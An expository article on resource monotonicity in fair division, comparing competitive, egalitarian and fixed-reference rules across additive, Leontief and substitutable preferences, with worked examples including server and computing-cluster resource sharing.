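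Even without welfarism, a rule may still have to equalise welfare. Chen and Maskin don't assume welfarism, but they show that a rule must equalise utilities if it is efficient, treats identical people equally, and ensures that neither person loses when anyone's technology improves. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (1985), Samet and Kalai study groups whose subgroups can also cooperate. They find that, given some other weak conditions, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. Yves Sprumont's *Axiomatizing Ordinal Welfare Egalitarianism When Preferences Vary* (1996) belongs to the same line of work.

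Equal welfare faces several objections. It requires comparing utilities between people, which Moulin considers reasonable for distances or vitamins but not for someone's taste for cake or art. It can also reward people for being hard to please, since those who get less out of each unit receive more units. And it can require talented people to support others. In one of Moulin's examples, two people each have 20 hours to divide between leisure and growing corn, and each person's utility is the smaller of their hours of leisure and their units of corn. At first, both grow one unit an hour and have a utility of 10. Then person 1 learns to grow two units an hour.

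| | person 1 | person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 |
| Maximising total utility | 6.7 | 20 |
| Maximising the product | 10 | 15 |
| Equalising utilities | 12 | 12 |
| Each keeps what they grow | 13.3 | 10 |

Maximising the total makes person 1 worse off for having become more productive, which Moulin calls the slavery of the talented. Equalising avoids this, but person 1 has to hand over 4 units of corn. Someone who believes that people own their talents will prefer the last row, where nobody loses either. The common-ownership argument gives no reason to object to that row, because it applies to things the group owns together, so one can accept it for heirlooms without accepting it for skills.

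The theorems also leave some freedom in choosing a rule, because their conclusions depend on the other conditions and on the range of problems that a rule must handle. With goods and additive utilities, the competitive rule is resource monotonic but does not equalise utilities. In the earlier example of two heirs who like different items, it gives them utilities of 1 and 3.

Even a rule that equalises welfare need not compare agents' happiness. Thomson notes that such a rule can equalise gains on any continuous measure of welfare that represents each agent's preferences, such as the number of copies of some fixed bundle that the agent would find just as good as their share. These rules are resource monotonic for goods as long as the measure stays the same when the pile changes. The egalitarian rule described at the start does not meet this condition, because it measures each agent's utility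 as a fraction of their utility from the whole pile. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that it is not resource monotonic for goods, even with additive utilities.

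## Goods with additive utilities: the competitive rule is resource monotonic

With additive utilities, adding goods never makes anyone worse off under the competitive rule. In the example with two agents, agent 1 values a unit of $a$ at 1 and a unit of $b$ at 4, and agent 2 values them at 4 and 1. With one unit of each good, agent 1 gets $b$, agent 2 gets $a$, and each has a utility of 4. Now suppose only a ninth of a unit of $a$ is left.

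The competitive rule maximises the product of the utilities. Agent 2 cares relatively more about $a$, so consider the divisions in which agent 2 gets all of it and agent 1 gets a fraction $x$ of $b$:

$$U_1 = 4x, \qquad U_2 = \tfrac49 + (1 - x) = \tfrac{13}{9} - x.$$

The product $4x(\tfrac{13}{9} - x)$ is a parabola with zeros at $x = 0$ and $x = \tfrac{13}{9}$, so it peaks halfway between them, at $x = \tfrac{13}{18}$. The utilities are then 26/9 and 13/18, or about 2.89 and 0.72. Giving agent 1 some of $a$ is efficient only if agent 1 already has all of $b$, and by then the product is already falling. Both agents lose, although agent 1 had none of $a$ to begin with. Agent 2 has lost most of $a$ and now takes part of $b$ instead.

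The same calculation works for any amount of $a$:

| Units of $a$ | Who gets what | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | they share $b$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | agent 2 gets $a$, they share $b$ | 2.89 | 0.72 |
| 1/4 | agent 2 gets $a$, agent 1 gets $b$ | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | agent 2 gets $a$, agent 1 gets $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | agent 2 gets $a$, agent 1 gets $b$ | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | they share $a$, agent 1 gets $b$ | 5 | 20 |

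Neither agent's utility falls as the amount of $a$ increases. When there is less than a quarter of a unit of $a$, the agents share $b$, and agent 1's utility is four times agent 2's. Between a quarter of a unit and 4 units, neither good is shared, so agent 2 gets the whole benefit of any extra $a$ and agent 1's utility stays at 4. Above 4 units, agent 1 gets some $a$ too, and agent 2's utility is four times agent 1's.

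### Following the pile as it grows

The general proof follows the same path with any number of agents and goods. It appears in Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, and again in the 2017 paper by Bogomolnaia and colleagues. It relies on a test for competitive allocations that mentions neither prices nor the size of the pile. If everyone likes at least one good, an allocation is competitive exactly when all utilities are positive and, whenever agent $i$ gets some of good $a$,

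$$\frac{u_{ia}}{U_i} \ge \frac{u_{ja}}{U_j} \quad \text{for every agent } j.$$

The ratio $u_{ia}/U_i$ is the proportion by which another unit of $a$ would raise agent $i$'s utility. Each good goes only to agents whose utility it raises by the largest proportion, because moving a little of it from anyone else to one of these agents would increase the product of utilities.

As the goods grow steadily from the smaller pile to the larger one, we track the pattern of which agents get some of which goods.

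1. While the pattern stays the same, agents who share a good keep the same ratio of utilities. If $i$ and $j$ both get some of $a$, the test requires $u_{ia}/U_i = u_{ja}/U_j$, so $U_i/U_j$ equals $u_{ia}/u_{ja}$, which doesn't change. The same goes for indirect links. If 1 shares a good with 2, and 2 shares another with 3, the ratio between 1 and 3 is fixed as well.

2. Linked agents therefore gain or lose together, and they cannot lose. Between them they get all of certain goods, and the amounts of these goods never fall. If everyone in the group became worse off, they could go back to their old shares, so the allocation would not be efficient. An agent who shares nothing gets all of certain goods, and so cannot lose either.

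3. Each pattern applies over one unbroken stretch of the path. Suppose the same pattern is competitive at two points. Mixing the two allocations gives an allocation with that pattern for any pile in between. It also passes the test, because one can rewrite the inequality as $u_{ia}U_j \ge u_{ja}U_i$, and if this holds for two sets of utilities, it holds for any average of them. There are only finitely many patterns, so finitely many stretches cover the whole path.

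4. Utilities don't jump when the pattern changes. The combinations of utilities that the agents can reach change gradually as the pile grows, and only one combination maximises the product, so this combination also changes gradually.

Nobody's utility falls within a stretch or jumps down between two stretches, so nobody is worse off with the larger pile.

Step 1 needs additive utilities, since the value of a unit could otherwise depend on what else an agent has. The argument fails for bads at Step 4, because their competitive outcomes can change discontinuously.

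### The old goods never become more expensive

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) give a different proof in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*. They study the division of a cake, which represents a resource such as land or time. Agents may value different parts differently, and a share may consist of several separate pieces. A pile of divisible goods is the special case in which the cake consists of a few uniform slices. In general, an agent's value can vary continuously along the cake, so there may be no finite list of patterns to go through.

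They look at prices instead. Everyone has a budget of 1 both before and after the cake grows, so the two sets of prices are comparable. Suppose some of the old cake becomes more expensive, and let the dearer part be all of the old cake whose price rises. Let $k$ be the number of agents who buy some of the dearer part at the new prices.

At the new prices, the dearer part gives each of these $k$ agents the best value for money. At the old prices, it was cheaper and the rest of the old cake cost at least as much as it does now. The dearer part was therefore an even better deal then, and these agents must have spent their whole budgets on it, so its old price was at least $k$. At the new prices, the same agents buy all of it with a total budget of $k$, so its new price is at most $k$. This contradicts the assumption that its price went up.

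No part of the old cake becomes more expensive, so everyone can still afford their old share and will buy something else only if they like it at least as much. In the example, when $a$ grows from a ninth of a unit to a whole unit, the price of $a$ falls from about 5.54 to 1 per unit, and the price of $b$ falls from about 1.38 to 1. Agent 1 could buy only 13/18 of $b$ before and can now buy all of it.

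The same argument shows that the competitive rule is population monotonic. If one agent leaves, the others' shares are still a competitive division of what they hold. The departing agent's share is then an addition to their cake, so none of them loses.

The proof requires agents to buy only what gives them the best value for money. Some definitions of a competitive division of cake are looser, as the following example from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai shows.

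| | slice 1 | slice 2 | slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At prices of 0.2, 0.8 and 1, slice 1 is a bargain for Alice, but there is only one of it, so she spends the rest of her money on slice 2. Bob buys slice 3, and the utilities are (31, 20). At other prices, Bob gets slice 2 and the utilities are (30, 30). A rule that allows both outcomes fails the strict definition of resource monotonicity even when the cake stays the same. The stricter market excludes the first outcome. At a price of 0.2, Alice would want five times as much of slice 1 as there is, so its price has to rise to 1, which leaves her no money for slice 2.

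### Why the egalitarian rule fails

The egalitarian rule measures each agent's utility as a fraction of what they would get from the whole pile, and maximises the lowest fraction. Bogomolnaia and Moulin use an example with three agents to show that this rule isn't resource monotonic. The pile at first contains only $a$, $b$ and $c$, and then they add $d$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
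| agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before $d$ arrives, each agent gets their favourite good, worth 3 out of a total of 5. When $d$ arrives, the competitive rule splits it between agents 2 and 3, since agent 1 has no use for it. The utilities go from (3, 3, 3) to (3, 5, 5).

The egalitarian rule doesn't stop there. The whole pile is now worth 9 to agents 2 and 3, so a utility of 5 is only 5/9 of their total, while agent 1 still has 3/5. To make the fractions equal again, agent 1 has to give up some of $a$. If agent 1 keeps a fraction $x$ and the others split the rest, then

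$$\frac{3x}{5} = \frac{5 + \frac12(1-x)}{9},$$

which gives $x = 55/59$. Agent 1's utility falls from 3 to 165/59, or about 2.80. Agents 2 and 3 get 2/59 of $a$ each and end up with about 5.03. They gained from $d$, and now the rule also takes something from agent 1 to compensate them for a drop in their fractions.

This happens because the rule measures each agent's welfare relative to their total value for all the goods, which rises when $d$ is added. Agents 2 and 3 each count all of $d$ in their total, though they can't both have it. The more they value $d$, the worse off they look without it. Agent 1 would be better off if nobody found $d$, and so has a reason for sabotage. Agent 1 could also lie. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that if agent 1 reports a value of 2½ for $a$ instead of 3, the egalitarian rule lets agent 1 keep all of $a$.

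With only two agents, the egalitarian rule is resource monotonic, and it always makes their fractions equal. If a new good worth $d_2$ to agent 2 lowered agent 1's utility, agent 2 would have to gain more than $d_2$. Otherwise, both agents could keep their old shares and agent 2 could take the whole new good, which would be better for agent 1 and no worse for agent 2. Agent 2's fraction would then rise, because agent 2's utility would grow by more than $d_2$ while the total value of the goods to agent 2 grew by exactly $d_2$. Agent 1's fraction would fall, because agent 1's utility would drop while the total value of the goods to agent 1 did not. The fractions would no longer be equal, so the rule can't produce this outcome. The argument doesn't work with three agents because two of them may want the new good, and then neither can count on getting all of it.

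### Who gets the benefit of a new good

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also use an example with four agents in which the competitive and egalitarian rules differ sharply. Agent 1 likes only $a$, agent 2 likes only $b$ and agent 3 likes only $c$, while agent 4 likes all three equally. Each good is worth 1 to anyone who likes it. Adding the goods one at a time gives these utilities:

| Pile | Competitive: agent 1 | Competitive: agent 4 | Egalitarian: agent 1 | Egalitarian: agent 4 |
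|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a$, $b$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Nobody loses under either rule. Under the competitive rule, agent 1 gains when $b$ and $c$ arrive, even though it wants neither, because agent 4 spends less on $a$ once there are other goods to buy. Agent 1 gains nothing under the egalitarian rule, and agent 4 gets half of every new good.

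With all three goods, the competitive rule gives agent 4 exactly a fair share and each of the others three times theirs. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection that this is harsh on agent 4, but they think the egalitarian rule is too generous, since it gives agent 4 half of every good when a fair share is a quarter. Resource monotonicity doesn't settle this disagreement. It counts against the egalitarian rule only because of cases like the one with $d$, where someone loses.

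### Other ways of weighing utilities

The competitive rule maximises the product of the agents' utilities. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai study a broader family of rules, which apply an increasing function $w$ to each agent's utility and maximise the sum of the results. If $w$ is the logarithm, this is the same as maximising the product. They consider an absolute version of each rule, which uses the utilities $U_i$, and a relative version, which uses $U_i/T_i$, where $T_i$ is what the whole pile is worth to agent $i$.

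An absolute rule is resource monotonic if and only if $w$ is concave, which means that each further unit of utility adds no more to the sum than the one before. For example, suppose $w$ is not concave and the rule maximises the sum of squared utilities. Alice values a clock at 11 and Bob values it at 10. Giving it to Alice scores 121 and giving it to Bob scores 100, so Alice gets it. Then a rug is added that is worth 10 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If Alice keeps the clock, the score is now 121 + 100 = 221, but if Bob gets both, it is 20² = 400. (Splitting the clock always scores less than the better of these two options.) Because the rug has raised Bob's utility, the rule now gives him the clock too, and Alice is left with nothing.

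With a concave function the opposite happens. Suppose that Alice loses when the pile grows, Bob gains, and Bob now has something that used to be Alice's. The old division gave it to Alice, so a little of it then added at least as much to the sum in her hands as in his. Alice is now poorer and Bob richer, so extra utility for her counts at least as much as before, and extra utility for him counts no more. Giving a little of it back to Alice therefore doesn't lower the sum. These transfers can continue until nobody who is worse off has given up anything to someone who is better off. At that point, all those still worse off could take back their old shares without hurting anyone who gained, which would raise the sum. Since the sum is already as high as possible, there can be no such people.

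This leaves many absolute rules that are resource monotonic, but only one of them guarantees fair shares. Suppose there is a single good, worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The fair share guarantee requires an equal split. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the utilities gives Alice four fifths of the good, and maximising the lowest utility gives her one fifth. Only maximising the product of the utilities gives her half. The other absolute rules also depend on the scale of the agents' utilities, so an agent could get a different share by doubling all the values they report.

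The relative versions avoid the problem of scale, and some of them guarantee fair shares, but the growing yardstick causes trouble again. This is easiest to see with powers, $w(x) = x^p/p$, where the product is the case $p = 0$. In the relative version, the weight that the rule gives to a little extra utility for agent $i$ is

$$\frac{U_i^{\,p-1}}{T_i^{\,p}}.$$

Suppose a new good raises $T_i$ but goes to someone else. If $p$ is negative, agent $i$'s weight goes up, so the rule takes something from others to compensate $i$. The egalitarian rule is the extreme case. If $p$ is positive, agent $i$'s weight goes down, and $i$ may lose. If $p$ is zero, $T_i$ drops out, so the yardstick makes no difference.

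The following example with $p = 1$, where the rule simply adds up the fractions, shows how much someone can lose.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Bob | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Before $z$ arrives, all three totals are 10, so Alice gets $x$ and Carl gets $y$. Afterwards, the totals are 20 for Alice, 10 for Bob and 40 for Carl. Carl gets $z$, because it is three quarters of his total and only half of Alice's. Bob gets $x$, because it is 50 per cent of his total and now only 30 per cent of Alice's, and he also gets $y$. Alice's utility falls from 6 to 0 because $z$, which she values, raised her total.

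Here is how the main rules compare on the two conditions:

| What the rule maximises | Fair share guarantee | Resource monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | no | yes |
| Sum of fractions | no | no |
| Lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on | no | yes |
| Lowest fraction, then the next lowest, and so on (egalitarian) | yes | no |
| Product of utilities (competitive) | yes | yes |

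The result for the sum of utilities uses Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's weaker definition of resource monotonicity, because ties can lead to several outcomes with different utilities.

They prove more generally that the product is the only single-valued rule in these two families that is both resource monotonic and guarantees fair shares. Because the product also avoids envy, their result answers the question Berliant, Thomson and Dunz asked in 1992 of whether an envy-free rule for dividing cake could also be monotonic.

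The uniqueness result covers only rules that maximise a sum of this kind, so other rules might also qualify. Equal split does, although it is wasteful. The proof also uses problems with very many agents, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open which rules qualify when the number of agents is limited. The number of agents matters because the egalitarian rule is both fair and resource monotonic when there are two.

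### When everyone needs a single connected piece

The results for cakes allow a share to consist of many scattered pieces, which is often impractical for land or for time on a shared machine. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai found that if everyone must get one connected piece, no efficient rule that guarantees fair shares can be resource monotonic, even with only two people. Adding a fifth slice to the right-hand end of a four-slice cake is enough to prove this.

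| | slice 1 | slice 2 | slice 3 | slice 4 | new slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With four slices, each person's fair share is 4. Alice needs part of slice 1 to reach it, so she has to be on the left. The only efficient division that gives both a fair share cuts after slice 1, with utilities (6, 8). With five slices, Alice's fair share rises to 7. If she stays on the left, she needs the first three slices, which leaves Bob with only 2, less than his fair share. So she has to move to the right and take at least the last two slices. Bob then gets at most 6, so he is worse off than before.

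If Alice could have separate pieces, there would be no conflict. She would take the slices at both ends and Bob would keep the middle, giving utilities (12, 8). The competitive rule would choose the same division.

Two people can still have a resource monotonic rule with connected pieces if they require only weak efficiency, meaning that no other division would make everyone strictly better off. Each person marks the point that divides the cake into two pieces they value equally. The cut goes at the mark further to the right. Whoever made that mark gets the right piece, and the other person gets the left. Both get at least half the cake by their own values.

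This rule solves the problem with cut-and-choose from the earlier example. Alice valued the slices at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and Bob valued them at 1, 1, 3, 3 and 2, with the last slice arriving later. With four slices, Bob's mark is further to the right, two thirds of the way through slice 3. He gets a piece he values at 4, and Alice gets one she values at about 2.67. With five slices, both marks are at the end of slice 3, and the pieces are worth 5 to Bob and 3 to Alice. Both gain, whereas Bob lost under cut-and-choose because he started with 6 and ended with 5. The rule is resource monotonic for cakes that grow at the right-hand end, but it can fail if the cake grows on the left.

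For three or more people, a resource monotonic rule can guarantee fair shares if waste is allowed. It gives each person a connected piece worth exactly $1/n$ of the cake to them and discards the rest. As of 2017, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai had left open whether such a rule could also be weakly efficient.

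## Goods that are used together: efficiency and fair shares rule out resource monotonicity

Additive utilities treat goods as perfect substitutes. In *Competitive Fair Division under linear preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) consider this realistic for land, or for machines that do the same job. It is not realistic for goods that people use together, such as a computer's memory and processors. With such goods, the competitive rule can make someone worse off when there is more to divide, and so can every other efficient rule that guarantees fair shares.

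### Two users of a server

Alice and Bob share a server with 12 units of memory and 12 processors. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 processors, while each of Bob's needs 2 units of memory and 1 processor. They can run fractions of tasks, and each cares only about how many of their own tasks they run. With $m$ units of memory and $c$ processors, that number is

$$\min(m, c/2) \ \text{for Alice}, \qquad \min(m/2, c) \ \text{for Bob}.$$

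Economists call preferences for goods in fixed proportions Leontief preferences, after Wassily Leontief. For example, a computer user who needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio gains nothing from more processors once the memory has run out.

If Alice runs $a$ tasks and Bob runs $b$, they need $a + 2b$ units of memory and $2a + b$ processors. If each runs four tasks, they use all of both resources. If both run fewer than four, some of each resource is left over, so both could run more. Therefore, in every efficient allocation, at least one of them runs four or more tasks.

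Now suppose that a rule is efficient, guarantees fair shares and is resource monotonic.

1. Add 12 processors. Half of the pile is now 6 units of memory and 12 processors, with which Alice could run 6 tasks. The rule has to give her at least that many, so she takes at least 6 units of memory. Bob has at most 6 units left, enough for 3 tasks.
2. Bob must have had at most 3 tasks before, since otherwise the extra processors would have made him worse off.
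3. Add 12 units of memory instead. By the same argument with the roles swapped, Alice must have had at most 3 tasks before.
4. So with the original pile both had at most 3 tasks. But an efficient rule gives at least one of them 4, so no such rule exists.

The extra processors hurt Bob because they increase what Alice can do with half of the pile. To do that much, she needs memory that has to come from Bob.

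The next table shows how the results of some rules change as the number of processors grows and the memory stays at 12 units. Each pair gives Alice's tasks and then Bob's. Bob's fair share is 3 tasks throughout.

| Processors | Alice's fair share | Competitive | Egalitarian | Equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 6, 3 | 4.6, 3.7 | 4, 4 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 6, 3 | 5.1, 3.4 | 4, 4 |
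| 24 | 6 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the competitive rule, which still maximises the product of utilities here, Bob loses a whole task after three extra processors. He loses it more slowly under the egalitarian rule. Giving both the same number of tasks never hurts Bob, but it leaves Alice below her fair share when there are more than 16 processors. Maximising the total number of tasks is much worse for Bob. With 24 processors, Alice runs 12 tasks and he runs none, because her tasks use half as much memory as his.

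The earlier proof for additive utilities fails here because old goods can become more expensive when the pile grows, which cannot happen with additive utilities. With 12 processors and a budget of 1 each, a unit of either resource costs 1/12, and Bob can just afford 8 units of memory and 4 processors. With 24 processors, there are more than anyone can use, so their price falls to zero. If memory still cost 1/12, Alice and Bob would each want all 12 units of it. Its price therefore doubles to 1/6, and Bob can afford only 6 units.

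### The Moulin–Thomson theorem

In the server example, extra processors are completely useless without memory. One might hope that a little flexibility would remove the conflict. The theorem that Moulin and Thomson proved in 1988 shows that it does not. As Thomson states it, the result holds even if all preferences are:

- strictly monotonic, so that more of any good is always an improvement;
- convex, so that mixing two equally good bundles never gives a worse one;
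- homothetic, so that someone who prefers one bundle to another still prefers it when both bundles double.

Leontief preferences are convex and homothetic but not strictly monotonic. On a graph of memory against processors, the bundles a Leontief user finds equally good form a right angle. Moulin and Thomson's proof uses curves that are nearly right angles, so extra processors are always worth something, though very little.

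Lowering the guarantee does not help much either. Moulin and Thomson replace the fair share with any fixed positive fraction of the pile, however small, and the impossibility remains. For example, suppose each person sharing a more lopsided server is guaranteed only what they could do with 10 per cent of the pile. Alice's tasks need 1 unit of memory and 10 processors, Bob's need 10 units of memory and 1 processor, and there are 110 of each. Completing 10 tasks each would use up everything, so an efficient rule lets at least one of them complete 10 or more.

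If the number of processors rises to 1,100, a tenth of the pile is 11 units of memory and 110 processors, enough for 11 of Alice's tasks. That leaves Bob at most 99 units of memory, or 9.9 tasks, so by resource monotonicity he had at most 9.9 before. The same argument with added memory instead of processors shows that Alice also had at most 9.9, which contradicts efficiency.

The contradiction is narrow, at 9.9 tasks against 10. More lopsided tasks would widen the gap, but in examples of this kind it always stays below the guaranteed fraction, which is 10 per cent here. A smaller guarantee therefore leaves less room for flexibility in what people need. This fits Thomson's remark that the proofs for smaller fractions use curves closer to right angles.

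If the guarantee is zero, the conflict disappears, and some fairly even-handed rules are then both efficient and resource monotonic.

*Can everyone benefit from growth?* also shows that no efficient, resource monotonic rule can ensure that nobody gets more of every good than somebody else. This is a weak requirement, since it ignores preferences. The result therefore rules out combining efficiency and resource monotonicity with no envy on this class of preferences, because anyone who had less of every good than somebody else would envy them. Thomson adds that here too a weaker version fails, since such a rule cannot even ensure that nobody receives less than some small fixed percentage of what each other person receives.

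Another option is to weaken resource monotonicity and require only that nobody receives less of every good when the pile grows. Geanakoplos and Nalebuff (1988), in *On a Fundamental Conflict Between Equity and Efficiency*, proved that no efficient, envy-free rule meets even this condition. Their proof uses more than two people. According to Thomson, Moulin showed in 1991 that an efficient rule also cannot meet the condition if it guarantees each person a positive fraction of the pile, however small.

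In the server example, the competitive rule at first gives Bob 8 units of memory and 4 processors. After the extra processors arrive, he uses only 6 and 3, so he is worse off. A rule could formally meet the condition by giving him some of the 9 idle processors, but he would have no use for them.

### Measuring welfare against a fixed bundle

The fixed-reference egalitarian rule gives up the fair share guarantee and keeps both efficiency and resource monotonicity. Choose a reference bundle $r$, for example one unit of memory and one processor. Then measure each person's welfare by the number of copies of $r$ that they would find just as good as their share. In symbols, agent $i$'s welfare is the number $t_i$ for which

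$$u_i(z_i) = u_i(t_i\, r).$$

The rule picks an efficient allocation that makes this number the same for everyone. With 12 units of each resource, Alice and Bob run 4 tasks each. Either could run 4 tasks with 8 units of memory and 8 processors, so both are at level 8.

This rule is resource monotonic. When the pile grows, the old allocation is still possible, so the highest level that everyone can reach together cannot fall. With 12 more processors, the level stays at 8 because no memory was added, and neither loses.

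The ordinary egalitarian rule uses the whole pile as the reference bundle. This guarantees fair shares, but the reference changes when the pile does. With 12 processors, Alice and Bob are each as well off as they would be with two thirds of the pile, which is 8 units of memory and 8 processors. With 24 processors, each is as well off as with half of the pile, which is 6 units of memory and 12 processors. Bob needs memory more than processors, so the additional processors leave him worse off.

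Thomson points out that the fixed-reference rule also satisfies the replacement principle for any change in the pile, even one that brings more of one good and less of another. Suppose the server is replaced by one with 18 units of memory and 9 processors. The fixed-reference rule takes both users from 4 tasks to 3, while the competitive rule takes Alice down to 2.25 and Bob up to 4.5.

The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the reference bundle, and the choice affects who gets what. If the reference is one unit of memory and two processors, Alice gets 4.8 tasks from the original server and Bob gets 2.4, which is less than his fair share of 3. If the server has 24 processors and the reference stays the same, they get their fair shares of 6 and 3. In this example, each choice of reference gives both people at least their fair shares for one pile but not for the other.

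The shortfall can be large. In the lopsided example with 1,100 processors, Alice runs 10 tasks when the reference is one unit of each resource, but she could run 55 with half of the pile. Common ownership supports both a claim to a fair share of the present pile and a claim not to lose when the pile grows, and whether the shortfall is acceptable depends on which claim seems stronger.

### Computing clusters

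The server example is close to a practical problem. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a way to share a cluster of computers among users whose tasks need different mixtures of resources. A user's dominant resource is the one of which that user has the largest fraction, and the rule makes these fractions as equal as possible across users.

The slides for the talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* give an example of a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule gives user 1 three tasks, which take 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and user 2 two tasks, which take 6 of the 9 processors, so each user has two thirds of their dominant resource. A scheduler implements the rule by repeatedly giving the next task to the user with the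 smallest fraction of their dominant resource.

Dominant resource fairness is the egalitarian rule in another form. The resource of which a user takes the largest fraction is also the one that would run out first if the user had the whole cluster, so that fraction equals the user's tasks divided by the number the user could run alone. User 1, for example, runs 3 tasks, two thirds of the 4.5 it could run alone. Enlarging the cluster can therefore hurt a user under this rule too. If the memory in this example doubles to 36 gigabytes, user 1 goes from 3 tasks to 4.5, but user 2 drops from 2 tasks to 1.5.

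Ghodsi and colleagues list resource monotonicity as "unreachable" because it cannot be combined with efficiency and their share guarantee, which gives each of $n$ users at least $1/n$ of some resource. For tasks that need resources in fixed proportions, this guarantee amounts to the fair share guarantee, so the proof for Alice and Bob applies.

The rule is population monotonic, though, as long as every user needs some of every resource. When a user leaves, the others still have equal dominant fractions, so if one of them lost, all of them would lose, and the rule would not be efficient. This argument fails when the cluster grows, because the fractions are then fractions of a different total. After the memory doubles, both users' dominant fractions fall from two thirds to a half, yet user 1 runs more tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues note that the set of users can change every time a job finishes,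 so population monotonicity matters constantly in a data centre.

They also wanted users to have no reason to lie about what they need. They describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops to qualify. Users never gain by lying under dominant resource fairness, but they can under the competitive rule. In the cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes, the competitive rule gives user 2 about 1.64 tasks, which rises to 1.8 if user 2 claims to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1.

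*Egalitarian Division under Leontief Preferences* (Li and Xue, 2013) drops the fair share guarantee and describes a family of rules that are efficient, resource monotonic, population monotonic and free of envy. Under these rules, which include the fixed-reference rules, no group of users can gain by lying together. The paper also shows that any rule with all of these properties, along with equal treatment and consistency, belongs to the family.

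These rules let everyone choose a bundle from the same menu, which grows until the pile can supply no more. For Alice and Bob, the menu could be every bundle with up to 8 units of memory and 8 processors. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have chosen any other person's bundle, and a larger pile can only extend the menu.

With additive utilities, no envy implies fair shares, but with Leontief preferences it does not. When there are 24 processors and Alice and Bob each run 4 tasks, Alice does not envy Bob, because his 8 units of memory and 4 processors would let her run only 2 tasks. But half of the pile would let her run 6. These rules also do not contradict the Moulin–Thomson theorem about envy, because that theorem assumes that extra processors are always worth something.

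No envy is a rather weak requirement for goods that are used together. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) considers a web platform that shares whole graphics chips, processor cores and units of memory among its services. If every service needs at least two of the goods, the platform can always hand out everything without creating envy, but this may achieve very little. For example, if two services each need both memory and cores, giving all the memory to one and all the cores to the other creates no envy, because neither service can run anything with either share.

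### Goods that can replace one another

The competitive rule becomes resource monotonic again if people can replace one good with another easily enough. Thomson gives two conditions, based on work by Victor Polterovich and Vladimir Spivak in the early 1980s. Goods must be gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. They must also be normal, meaning that people buy more of them when their budgets grow. Tea and coffee may be gross substitutes, but memory and processors are not, since cheaper processors made Alice want more memory.

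To see why these conditions suffice, suppose everyone has a budget of 1 and some price rises when the pile grows. Say the price of coffee rises by the largest factor, and that it doubles. The change from old prices to new ones has two parts.

1. All prices double. This has the same effect as halving everyone's budget, so people buy less coffee.
2. The prices of the other goods come down to their actual new levels, while coffee stays where it is. Since the goods are gross substitutes, this does not make people buy more coffee.

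People now want less coffee than the old pile contained, but the new pile contains at least as much as the old one. Some coffee would remain unsold, so these prices cannot be competitive. Therefore no price can rise, and everyone can still afford their old share, as in Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's proof for additive utilities.

### Compensation in money

Heirs who divide furniture often make up the difference in cash. Moulin (1992) studied this case in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*, assuming that utilities are quasi-linear, meaning that each person's welfare is the money value of their goods plus any money they receive or minus any they pay. An efficient rule allocates the goods to maximize their total value and uses payments to divide that value among the people.

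The Shapley value is one way to set the payments. Imagine that people arrive one at a time, in random order, and that those present may use the whole pile. Each person gets the amount by which their arrival raises the total value the group can achieve, averaged over all orders of arrival. With two people, if $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are what Alice and Bob could achieve alone and $v(AB)$ is what they could achieve together, Bob's welfare is

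$$\tfrac12 v(B) + \tfrac12\big[v(AB) - v(A)\big].$$

Allowing payments between users does not by itself restore resource monotonicity. Suppose each task on the original server is worth 1 euro to the person who runs it. Either user could run 6 tasks alone, and together they can run 8, so each gets 4 euros. With 12 more processors, Alice could run 12 tasks alone, Bob could still run only 6, and together they can run at most 12. Alice runs all 12 and pays Bob 3 euros, so he again goes from 4 to 3. The new processors add 6 euros to what Alice could get alone but only 4 to what the two can get together, so the amount Bob adds by joining her falls from 2 euros to 0.

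This cannot happen to two people if goods are substitutes, meaning that an extra unit is worth no more to someone who already has more goods. Alice has the whole pile when she is alone and only part of it when she shares with Bob, so extra goods are worth at least as much to her when she shares. Giving them all to her would therefore raise $v(AB)$ by at least as much as $v(A)$, and the best use of them does at least as well. Since neither $v(AB) - v(A)$ nor $v(B)$ falls, Bob cannot lose. The same holds for Alice.

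For larger groups, Thomson's condition concerns the value each possible group could achieve with the whole pile. An extra unit of a good must add no more to this value when the group has more of that good or any other. With one good besides money, diminishing returns are enough. With two, it is enough that each person's value function is concave and that more of one good never makes the other more valuable. With many goods, Thomson's conditions include gross substitutes and smooth, strictly diminishing returns.

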